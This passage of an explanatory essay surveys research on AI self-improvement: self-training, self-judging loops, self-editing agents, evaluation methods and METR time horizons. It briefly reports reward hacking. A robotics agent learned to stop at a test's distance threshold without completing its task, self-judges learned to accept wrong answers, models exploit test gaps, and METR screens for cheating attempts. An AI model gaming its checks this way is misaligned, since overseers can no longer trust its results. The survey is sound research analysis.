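The middle column is the fairer comparison, since STaR also had the correct answers. On CommonsenseQA, training without self-written reasoning produced most of the gain over the starting model, and adding that reasoning produced the last 12.5 points. This brought GPT-J level with a model 30 times its size that had trained on answers only. The mathematics result took 46 rounds, the last ten with hints, and the model still got nine problems in ten wrong. Some bad reasoning also passed the filter, because CommonsenseQA questions have five answer options and a guess is right a fifth of the time.

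*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced SPIN, which has no right-or-wrong check. The model answers prompts for which good answers already exist, and training makes those answers more probable relative to the model's own. If p_t(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y in round t, and p_target(y) is its share in the supplied data, then under ideal conditions

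p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y) · (p_target(y) / p_t(y))^(1/λ)

where λ controls how cautiously the model changes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the supplied data favours the first 80% of the time while the model gives it only 20% of the time. With λ at 2, the model's share rises to 50%, 67%, 74% and then 77%. Each round gains less than the one before, and the share never passes 80%.

The experiment started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a model with 7 billion weights that had already trained on the same conversations. Its average score on six tests rose by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and the gains were close to zero by the fourth. The paper concludes that human data limits how far the method can improve a model, though in this experiment the limit came from another model's output, because OpenAI's Turbo models had generated the conversations.

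### Fewer human examples

*Self-Instruct* (2022) reduced the human contribution to 175 tasks. The model uses a few of these as examples to write new tasks, then answers them to produce training data. Filters discard tasks too similar to earlier ones, which keeps the collection varied but doesn't ensure that the answers are correct.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had the model grade its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of five. Training then made the highest-scoring answer more probable than the lowest-scoring one. Because the model used the same weights to write and to grade, a round of training could improve both abilities.

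The first model won 9.94% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4. Two rounds of self-training raised this to 15.38% and then 20.44%, so the gains had barely shrunk when the experiment ended. The model's grading improved too, from 78.7% to 81.7% agreement with people about which of two answers was better.

The evidence for these gains is weaker than for STaR's. The average answer more than doubled in length, and language models used as judges tend to favour long answers. The researchers' own blind ratings also favoured the later models, but covered only 50 prompts. Accuracy on GSM8K, where longer answers score no higher, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addressed this weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of its reasoning separately.

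### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning is training that makes rewarded behaviour more probable. The reward is verifiable if a program can decide it, for example by comparing a final answer with the key or by running a piece of code against tests. STaR is a crude version of this. Zelikman and colleagues give the direction in which an ideal version would adjust the weights:

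∇J = Σ E[ 1(answer is right) · ∇ log p(reasoning, answer | question) ]

The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It multiplies the change in weights that would make the reasoning behind that answer more probable, so wrong attempts don't change the weights.

A common refinement also uses failed attempts, by comparing them with successful attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25, so training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem only once in a thousand attempts, that chance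 is under 2%, and nearly all the computing power spent on the problem is wasted.

The method suits code and mathematics because the check is quick, takes little computing power and doesn't rely on the model's judgment of its own answer, so a company can run it millions of times. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked checks from most to least reliable: proof checkers, software tests, models used as judges, and a model's confidence in its own answer. They observe that self-improvement has been stronger where the check is stronger, but this is their impression of the literature and they did not measure it. Even tests can miss bugs, and a model trained to pass them may learn to exploit what they miss.

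A reliable check doesn't guarantee steady progress either. In one experiment described by Chen and colleagues, a model trained on code with a genuine pass-or-fail reward improved at first and then collapsed in the same run, sometimes to a success rate near zero. Standard techniques for keeping the weights close to their earlier values did not prevent the collapse.

### Problems the model sets itself

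In ordinary reinforcement learning, people have to supply the problems. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, instead use one starting model as both a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which answers them. The proposer earns a reward for problems at the edge of the solver's ability, because the solver learns nothing from problems that are too easy or too hard. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder problems. Neither method uses human-written tasks, though the starting model had already learned from a great deal of human text.

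The two methods differ in how they check answers. Absolute Zero sets problems about computer programs and runs the code to find the right answer. R-Zero has the solver attempt each problem many times and treats the most common answer as correct. If the solver's wrong attempts all give the same answer, a vote among 11 attempts picks the right answer about 75% of the time when the solver is right 60% of the time, but only about 25% of the time when it is right 40% of the time. Voting is therefore least reliable on the hard problems that the proposer is rewarded for finding.

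Chen and colleagues report that this kind of self-play works very well where a program can check the answers. But the proposer may settle on a narrow range of problems that reliably earn the reward, leaving the solver with nothing new to learn. One study in their survey found that such loops collapse unless researchers control both which problems enter the training data and how closely the reward depends on something outside the model.

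SEAL, the method in which a model writes its own training material, uses a slower check, because a training run has to finish before anyone can see whether the material helped. SEAL is closer to the recursion Good imagined, because the model learns how to teach itself. It also takes a lot of compute, since each new set of material requires its own training run.

A newer method, which spread quickly in 2026, uses hints, as STaR did. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a reference solution, while another copy, the student, attempts the problem without it. Training then moves the student's choice of each word towards the teacher's, which gives far more detailed guidance than a single mark for the whole answer. But a teacher that has seen the solution writes shorter, more direct text, and Chen and colleagues cite an analysis in which the student mostly picked up this style. The basic version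 of the method consistently failed on models that reason at length.

### New ability or greater reliability

Researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model anything new. Some argue that it only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that it could already find. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts before training and 80% afterwards. With 200 attempts, the original model would have had a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once. A fair test is therefore to give the original model many attempts and check whether the trained model solves any problems that the original never does.

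Several results fit the view that training on its own output mainly helps a model use what it already knows. LaTRO, a method in the survey by Chen and colleagues, improves reasoning without any outside reward, so it can hardly be adding knowledge. Yuan and colleagues thought their self-rewarding model was mainly making better use of its existing knowledge. STaR also needed a starting model with some ability, and GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic.

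STaR's arithmetic experiment is hard to describe as bringing out an existing ability. Before training, GPT-J could add two-digit numbers less than 1% of the time, and longer ones almost never. After 16 rounds of training, it was right on 89.5% of sums of up to five digits. When trained without hints, it generally learned longer sums only after it could do shorter ones. In another run, with longer sums in the training data, it solved many nine- and ten-digit additions, which were longer than any it had trained on. The improvement did depend on information from the answer key.

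Both sides are probably right about different cases. A single round of training can reward only what the model sometimes does, but after that round the model may sometimes do things it couldn't do before. However, Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 result on procedures that models can carry out when instructed but can't learn from worked examples, however many rounds they train.

Even a gain in reliability alone would matter for step 1, because errors compound over a long job, as they did for Auto-GPT. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing a 20-step job without a mistake from about 12% to about 82%. An agent that runs AI experiments needs this reliability more than occasional brilliant ideas.

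### Judges that drift

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a training loop with no outside check. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, answered GSM8K problems and judged its own answers without seeing the key. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also marked the answers against the key, without showing the model the results. After two rounds, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

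At the start, about 21 of every 100 answers were right. The judge accepted 20 of these, along with about 51 of the 79 wrong ones. Since most accepted answers were wrong, training mostly taught the model to make wrong answers look acceptable. By the end, the judge accepted about 91% of them. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded matches with the answer key instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points.

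A panel of three models from different companies still passed 55% of the wrong answers, even though it accepted an answer only if all three agreed. When the judge had to commit to its own solution before using the answer in front of it, it accepted only about 1% of wrong answers. When it was told to recompute the answer without this commitment, it accepted 72%.

Zhou had deliberately stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept accuracy low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong:

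pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

With reasoning allowed, models started at 76–88% accuracy and the gap after self-play was only 9 to 13 points. The headline result therefore exaggerates the danger for ordinary use on easy problems. But a system trying to improve itself most needs a judge on problems it usually gets wrong, where drift can be greatest. Having the judge solve the problem first also helps less on these problems, because a judge that can't find the right answer can't recognise it.

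### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare parts of their original training data and eventually degenerate. Chen and colleagues treat this result as the main evidence for the pessimistic view of self-training.

Models trained on earlier models' output can lose rare subjects by chance. Suppose 1% of real documents mention a rare disease, and each new model learns from 100 documents written by the last one. The chance that none of the first 100 mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never sees the disease and won't write about it, so no later model can recover it. The chance of losing it rises to about 53% after two rounds and above 80% after ten. The average number of mentions across runs doesn't fall, because in some runs the disease becomes more common by luck.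 But most runs lose it, and they lose every other rare subject in the same way.

The standard reply is that models don't have to train only on their own output. If half of each training set consists of fresh real documents, those 50 documents have about a 39% chance of including the disease in any round. A model that stops mentioning the disease will then typically start mentioning it again within two or three rounds. Keeping the original documents in every training set works even better. SPIN did something similar by comparing the model's answers with the same set of supplied answers in every round.

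A correctness check also removes much of the bad output, but it doesn't preserve variety. If a problem has five valid solutions and the model usually finds one of them, training on successes will make the other four rarer. Chen and colleagues conclude that models degrade in a completely closed loop and that practical systems can avoid such a loop, but that nobody has established how little outside data is enough. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model could improve forever in isolation, but it is weak evidence against continued improvement at companies that can buy data, run programs and hire people to check results.

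### Whether the gains compound

Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, came closest to testing step 2. In their method, MASS, a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, designed a way to divide a research task among copies of itself, judged the results and revised the design. It then ran its best design 18 times per task and ranked the outcomes. Training on the records of the best runs produced the model for the next cycle. Lee and colleagues completed two cycles, using eight artificial research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy.

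| Test | Starting model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programming) | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| MLR-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (complete research projects) | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| DSBench (data analysis) | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 37.3% | 35.2% |

The result on MLR-Bench is a clear gain, but the changes on DSBench and Terminal-Bench are small enough to be chance. On three research tasks kept out of training, stronger models judged the new model's work better than the original's in 53.9% of decided comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The second new model also beat the first by more than the first had beaten the original, as would happen if the gains were compounding. But this evidence comes from only two cycles and three tasks, and Zhou's experiment shows that judges from other companies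 can share a model's blind spots.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether training had made the model a better improver. They had the original model carry out its own designs and those of the once-trained model. The judges preferred the results of the once-trained model's designs in 64% of comparisons. Because the same model carried out both sets, better execution can't explain the difference. This is evidence of recursion, although the model had trained on most of the 12 tasks. To establish compounding, researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several generations and find growing gains. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) set this standard in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a census of 114 studies.

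The self-training experiments are strong evidence for a modest version of step 1, since models have repeatedly improved their own weights where an answer key or a program could check the results. The evidence for step 2 is much weaker. SPIN's gains had nearly vanished by the fourth round, STaR took dozens of rounds to gain a few points in mathematics, and the experiments whose gains had not yet faded ended after two rounds.

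In nearly all of this work, people wrote the training procedure and the model could not change it. Chen and colleagues describe a company's training process in which models carried learned behaviour from one campaign to the next, but retained nothing about how to run a campaign better. The researchers had to work that out again each time.

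## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own code

An agent that edits code can go further than a model that trains itself, because both its scaffold and the program that proposes changes to the scaffold are code. In most of these experiments, the agent rewrites its tools, its stored skills or a piece of research software, while the weights stay fixed, as they did in Auto-GPT. Many of the resulting agents perform much better than the original agents. It is harder to tell whether they have also become better at making improvements, which step 2 requires.

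### From proof to testing

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and a measure of success, u. One part of the program searches through possible proofs, and the machine makes a change only when it has proved that

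E[u | make this change now] > E[u | keep searching]

The right side includes the value of any better change the machine might find later, so a small improvement doesn't qualify if waiting would be better. The proof searcher is part of the code, so the machine could rewrite that too.

Nobody can meet this standard for an agent built on a language model, because the proof would have to predict how the model will respond to a new tool on tasks it has never seen. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds like an obvious benefit but may confuse an agent that works differently from the one it suited. Researchers therefore replaced proof with testing. They let the agent change its code, then score the new version on a set of tasks. This is practical, but a good score doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a change can score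 well by luck or help only on the tasks in the test.

### STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP, a 2023 method, began with an improver, a short program that asked a language model for several better versions of another program and returned the one with the highest score. Zelikman and colleagues then ran the improver on its own code. With GPT-4, it rewrote itself to use more elaborate search methods, such as genetic algorithms, and did better than the original on tasks it had not practised on. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, its solutions scored about 75%, compared with about 21% for the original's. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that the rewritten improver did not help when the model was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. This kind of loop seems to need a fairly capable model to be useful.

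The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the idea to a complete coding agent. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. A fixed procedure uses the logs of the parent's test tasks to write an instruction for one new feature.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
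4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones, because a poor version can lead to a good one. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run scored worse than their own parents.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each of two tests. In SWE-bench, agents fix problems in real software, and in Polyglot, they complete programming exercises in several languages. The researchers then ran the best agents with other models and on the other test.

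| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, full test | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench agent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench agent, moved to Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, moved to SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

All the gains carried over to some extent, though the last was small. The agent made sensible changes that a human developer might have made. It learned to view part of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. It matched the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had checked, but did worse than the best commercial agents. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and a great many paid calls to the model.

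Part of the gain came from luck or from fitting particular tasks closely. The score rose by 24 percentage points, from 14% to 38%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full test.

Later systems in this family show a larger gap. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which compares an agent's work with that of an agent from another branch of the archive, raised its score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. According to Chen and colleagues, the same scaffold gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two SWE-bench tests not used in the search. An agent's score can also predict its descendants' performance poorly. Ren and colleagues describe the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which therefore uses the descendants' performance to guide the search.

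### AlphaEvolve and autoresearch

Other systems edit a separate program rather than the agent's own code. Google DeepMind announced one of these, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. The user supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes an automatic test. Gemini models then propose edits, and the system keeps the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. DeepMind also reported that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity, and that faster training code cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%.

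AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so in the last result it sped up the training of its own underlying model. But at 1% per generation, halving the training time would take about 69 generations, and the easiest savings probably come first.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a small project that lets a coding agent do simple AI research. The agent may edit one file, which contains the training code for a small language model. It changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, measures how well the model predicts text held back from training, and keeps the change if the result improves. The agent can run about a hundred experiments a night on a single chip.

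Karpathy reported that in about two days an agent tried roughly 700 changes to his training code and found about 20 that helped. These changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. This is a real gain, since an expert had already tuned the code by hand. But the agent itself did not change, and the model it improved was far too weak to replace it.

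### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that wrote its instructions, and people had designed that procedure for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues moved the procedure into the code that the agent can change. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another, the improver, that can rewrite both parts.

They tried this on two jobs other than coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. Each method had five runs of 100 iterations. The scores are medians on tasks not used in the search.

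| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagent with its improver frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |

In paper review, the first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the right format. A hand-built reviewer scored 0.630. The hyperagent's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was too small to rule out chance, but the hyperagent needed no adaptation by hand. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large a gain as the original Darwin Gödel Machine's.

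In the more important experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested the improvers. They froze the improvers of hyperagents from these two jobs and gave them 50 attempts at building an agent to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original improver had a median gain of zero, while the evolved improvers produced much better graders. The evolved improvers had acquired a lasting memory and a way of tracking which changes had worked, both useful for almost any job. The original improver was a weak baseline, though, since it usually failed even to fix the answer format.

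### Why a better agent does not prove a better improver

Suppose an agent solves 20% of a set of tasks. In the first round, its original improver makes 25 attempts at editing the agent and raises its score to 30%. The improver also rewrites itself. In the second round, the new improver makes 25 attempts and raises the agent's score to 50%. The gain has doubled from 10 points to 20, so the improver seems to have become twice as good.

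The run leaves half of the relevant table empty:

| | Starting from the 20% agent | Starting from the 30% agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original improver | reaches 30% | ? |
| New improver | ? | reaches 50% |

The first round may have fixed a faulty file viewer, after which any improver could have made quick progress. In that case, the original improver would also have reached 50% in the second round. To check this with a swap test, researchers give each improver an identical copy of the 30% agent and 25 attempts to improve it, then test the results on fresh tasks. If the original improver reaches 38% and the new one reaches 50%, the new improver is better by 12 percentage points from that starting point. If both reach 50%, the new improver is no better, and the acceleration came entirely from the agent it was working on.

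In symbols, let g(s, I) be the expected gain when improver I works on agent s with a fixed budget. The swap test measures

g(s, I_new) − g(s, I_old)

with the same s in both terms. An ordinary run never does this, because the agent and the improver change together. Chen and colleagues prove that if the agent's state fully determines its improver, no amount of data from ordinary runs can separate the two explanations. The mistake can also go the other way. An agent that already solves 95% of its tasks can gain at most 5 points, so its progress will slow even if its improver is getting better.

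In the third row of the Hyperagents table, the improver is frozen. Comparing it with an improver that can change shows whether those changes help over a whole run. But after a few rounds the two improvers are working on different agents, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better with the same agent.

A loop can be very useful even if the improver never changes. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a fixed improver revised an agent's skills and its way of tracking progress. Claude Opus 5's success rate on simulated retail tasks rose from 72.4% to 87.9%. In *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents learning legal work also stored reflections on how they had learned, which could in principle make them better learners. The share of new tasks they completed in full rose from 30% to 55% with one model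 and from 35% to 46% with another. These scores measure the agents' performance after the process, so they don't show whether the agents became better at learning.

### What 90 studies tested

Researchers rarely make the necessary comparison, according to a census by Chen and colleagues. They searched a large preprint archive, up to 17 October 2026, for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. They found 173 papers, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September. They judged that 114 of the 173 described a working loop with an experiment, and 90 of these called their own system recursively self-improving.

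| What the study reported | Share of the 90 |
|---|---|
| A test that went at least partly beyond the tasks used in development, or whose separation from them was unclear | 90% |
| A test on tasks that had played no part in choosing the final version | 60% |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 37% |
| Checked results from two or more runs of the whole loop | 22% |
| A control run with missing or random feedback | 19% |

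The second row matters because a loop that tries many changes will find some that score well by luck. Suppose it tries 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, it will accept about four changes on average, and its final score will exceed its first by about 2.5 standard deviations. For an agent with an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, that is a gain of about 16 percentage points. In practice the errors are often correlated, which can make the effect smaller. Testing on new tasks shows whether a gain is real, and a control run with random feedback measures how much of it comes from luck.

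A loop can also pass its own tests without making progress. In one robotics study from the census, the agent passed a series of tests for each new skill, but in 123 rounds it never completed the task it was meant to learn. The test for reaching an object accepted any point within a certain distance of it, and the agent had learned to stop exactly at that distance.

Repeating the whole loop shows whether a good result was a fluke, but it is expensive. That probably explains why 73% of the studies reported only one run or didn't report the number of runs. A research group that has paid for two weeks of model calls may not be able to afford four more runs.

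The evidence is thinnest for better improvers. Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed to have produced one, and 23 of these reported some relevant comparison, nearly always in favour of their own method:

- 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same start and with the same budget
- 3 used the same start but did not say that the budgets were equal
- 7 compared a changing improver with a frozen one
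- 9 made some other comparison, for example with a rival method

The four full swap tests include STOP, which had mixed results across models, and MASS, which updated a model's weights. In a third, on a system called MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a copy of an agent, compared with 4.9 for the original improver. The later improver also did better in the fourth test.

The census has weaknesses. A language model did the first round of coding, and when a person independently coded a random sample of the papers, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 disagreements. In the corrected sample, only 45% of the studies that called their systems recursively self-improving had tested on held-out tasks, and 14% had checked two or more reruns. The evidence is therefore probably weaker than the main figures suggest. The comparisons of improvers are more reliable, because a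 second coder assessed all of them separately. The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase, although a set of 20 well-known studies showed a similar pattern.

At least two results have since strengthened the case. Chen and colleagues had not counted the mathematics-grading experiment in *Hyperagents*, because it moved the whole agent to the new task, not just the improver. The November version of *Hyperagents* answers most of this objection by reporting a further test in which nearly all of the benefit came from the improver.

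In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote the improver as a set of instructions that an agent follows to write other instructions, and let it revise itself on a few practice jobs. The original and revised improvers were then each used to write instructions for 83 tasks, from the same blank starting point and with at most four candidates per task. Agents succeeded 60.7% of the time with the revised improver's instructions, up from 55.9% with the original's. An agent following the revised improver was less ready to accept that a fix had worked. The revision used about as many tokens as writing instructions for eleven tasks, which is modest when spread over 83. Success rose by 24 points in mathematics, which had only five tasks, and fell slightly in science and cybersecurity.

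### Whether the gains carry over to other tasks

If an agent improves only on the kind of task it practised, a company can't count on the gains to speed up research in general. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used six games to test whether gains carry over. The researchers let three self-improvement methods, including Hyperagents, revise an agent while it played one game, then tested it on games increasingly different from that one.

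| What the agent faced | Cases in which it improved |
|---|---|
| The same game at the same difficulty, new instances | 16 of 18 |
| The same game, harder | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different ability (Hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

Agents usually improved on new instances of the same game, but on a different game they improved only about half the time. With all three methods, agents improved at one reasoning game after practising another, but got slightly worse when the order was reversed. Practice on a different game sometimes helped more than practice on the game itself. Two of the six games had only five test tasks each, so single results mean little. In 8 of 18 cases, agents did worse than before when they repeated a game they had already played, so later changes may have damaged earlier gains.

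Other benchmarks come closer to AI research. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), an agent designs training data for a separate model. The benchmark fixes the training and testing, so only the choice of data can affect the score. Chen and colleagues report that 78% of the searches that continued after reaching their best score ended with a worse one. This figure overstates the problem, because by definition no later attempt could beat the best one. But it does show that the newest version is often not the best, and that agents don't reliably turn feedback into better ideas.

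*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can improve training algorithms. This could be the part of the process that matters most, because a better algorithm would help every later model, including the one that runs the next agent. An agent gets four hours on one advanced chip to rewrite the algorithm in each of ten research projects. The evaluators then train from scratch with the new code for up to 12 hours and score the result with a test the agent has never seen. The project's original algorithm scores 0.1, and the best possible result scores 1.0. Training from scratch prevents an agent from scoring well merely by managing a single run carefully, which has been a problem with older tests. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tests whether experience from one set of scientific tasks helps with new ones in four fields.

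### How far the experiments support compounding

These experiments provide strong evidence for step 1 in the case of scaffolds and small research programs. Agents have improved the code they run on, and some of the gains remained when the model or task was changed.

For step 2, STOP, *Skill∞* and the grading experiment in *Hyperagents* together show, with different designs, that an improver can produce a better improver. A single gain does not establish compounding, which would appear in repeated swap tests as each new improver beating the one before it by a larger margin, such as 5 points, then 6, then 8. Two studies in the census compared improvers from several successive rounds on the same starting agent or model and found that later ones did better. However, neither clearly matched the budgets, and the longest series covered only five improvers.

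Few researchers have run a test that could show whether gains compound, so the lack of a demonstration tells us little about whether they would. Even a null result can be uninformative. A study of a system called AIDE² compared two agents as improvers, one discovered by the system and one engineered by people. From the same starting point, their results were 0.780 and 0.782, but with only three runs each, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

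There is also some evidence that the improvements don't compound strongly. In one study that ran three rounds, the average gain on outside tests fell from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4. Another system did best after two rounds and got worse at financial tasks in the third. If strong compounding were easy to produce with a frozen model and a few rounds of editing, some of these studies would probably have found it, since researchers had good reason to report it.

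That is evidence against an Auto-GPT-like agent on someone's computer becoming superintelligent by rewriting its own code. It is much weaker evidence about a loop that also trains new models, because a scaffold can only make better use of the model inside it. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose by about ten points without further edits to its code. AI companies can combine both kinds of improvement, but few people who test self-editing agents can afford to train a frontier model between rounds.

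## Tests of how long agents can work alone

An AI company that combined self-editing agents with the training of new models would need someone to run the project for the months between one generation and the next. People often argue against giving AI this job because agents break down on long tasks, as Auto-GPT did. Agents have since become much better at long tasks that have a clear goal and can be checked quickly, but they have improved less at tasks that can't be checked quickly.

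### How errors add up

Errors compounded over Auto-GPT's longer jobs, and they compound even for a much more reliable agent. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the result, its chance of completing a 100-step job is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and its chance of completing a job of about 69 steps is 50%. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, it has a 50% chance of completing a job of about 690 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, which a user might not notice in conversation, therefore lets the agent do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

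Repairing mistakes has a similar effect. If the agent in the example notices and fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But the agent needs some sign of an error before it can repair it, such as the message a program produces when it crashes. A badly chosen experiment may give no such sign, because it can run without crashing and still produce a meaningless number.

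This simple model makes a prediction that we can test. If an agent makes fatal errors at a constant rate λ per minute of work, measured in human working time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

P(t) = e^(−λt)

If an agent fails at a constant rate λ per unit of task length, it succeeds half the time on tasks of length 0.693/λ (its 50% horizon) and 80% of the time on tasks of length 0.223/λ (its 80% horizon). The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, however good or bad the agent is.

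### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon partly because agents struggled more with long sequences of actions than with single steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
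2. It connects a model to a scaffold and adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set.
3. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger set.
4. Software and human reviewers look for attempts that earned a good score by cheating.
5. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

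where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that an agent can replace an experienced employee for two hours, because METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project. Their times are closer to those of a new hire.

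The results don't fit a constant failure rate. In METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which episode 47 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) rounds to 4 hours 50 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Its ratio is 0.09, less than a third of what a constant failure rate predicts.

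The likely reason is that agents' failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors occurred at a constant rate, it would have had a similar chance of success on all of them. Some tasks apparently needed a skill or an idea that GPT-5 didn't have, regardless of their length.

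A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose 16% of tasks at every length are impossible for the agent, and it makes random errors on the others:

P(t) = 0.84 · e^(−λt)

The 50% horizon is then 0.519/λ and the 80% horizon is 0.049/λ, so the 80% horizon is about 0.09 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5's two figures alone can't show that 16% of the tasks were impossible, but they are consistent with the idea that a fairly small number of impossible tasks can keep the 80% horizon low while the 50% horizon rises.

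This also limits how much recovery and repeated attempts can help. If an agent fails at random half the time, a second attempt raises its chance of succeeding at least once to 75%. With GPT-5's pattern of failures, even unlimited attempts would have left about a third of the tasks undone.

### From minutes to more than 16 hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), gives most of the series from METR's famous chart. The table combines his rounded figures with METR's for GPT-4, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

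| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |

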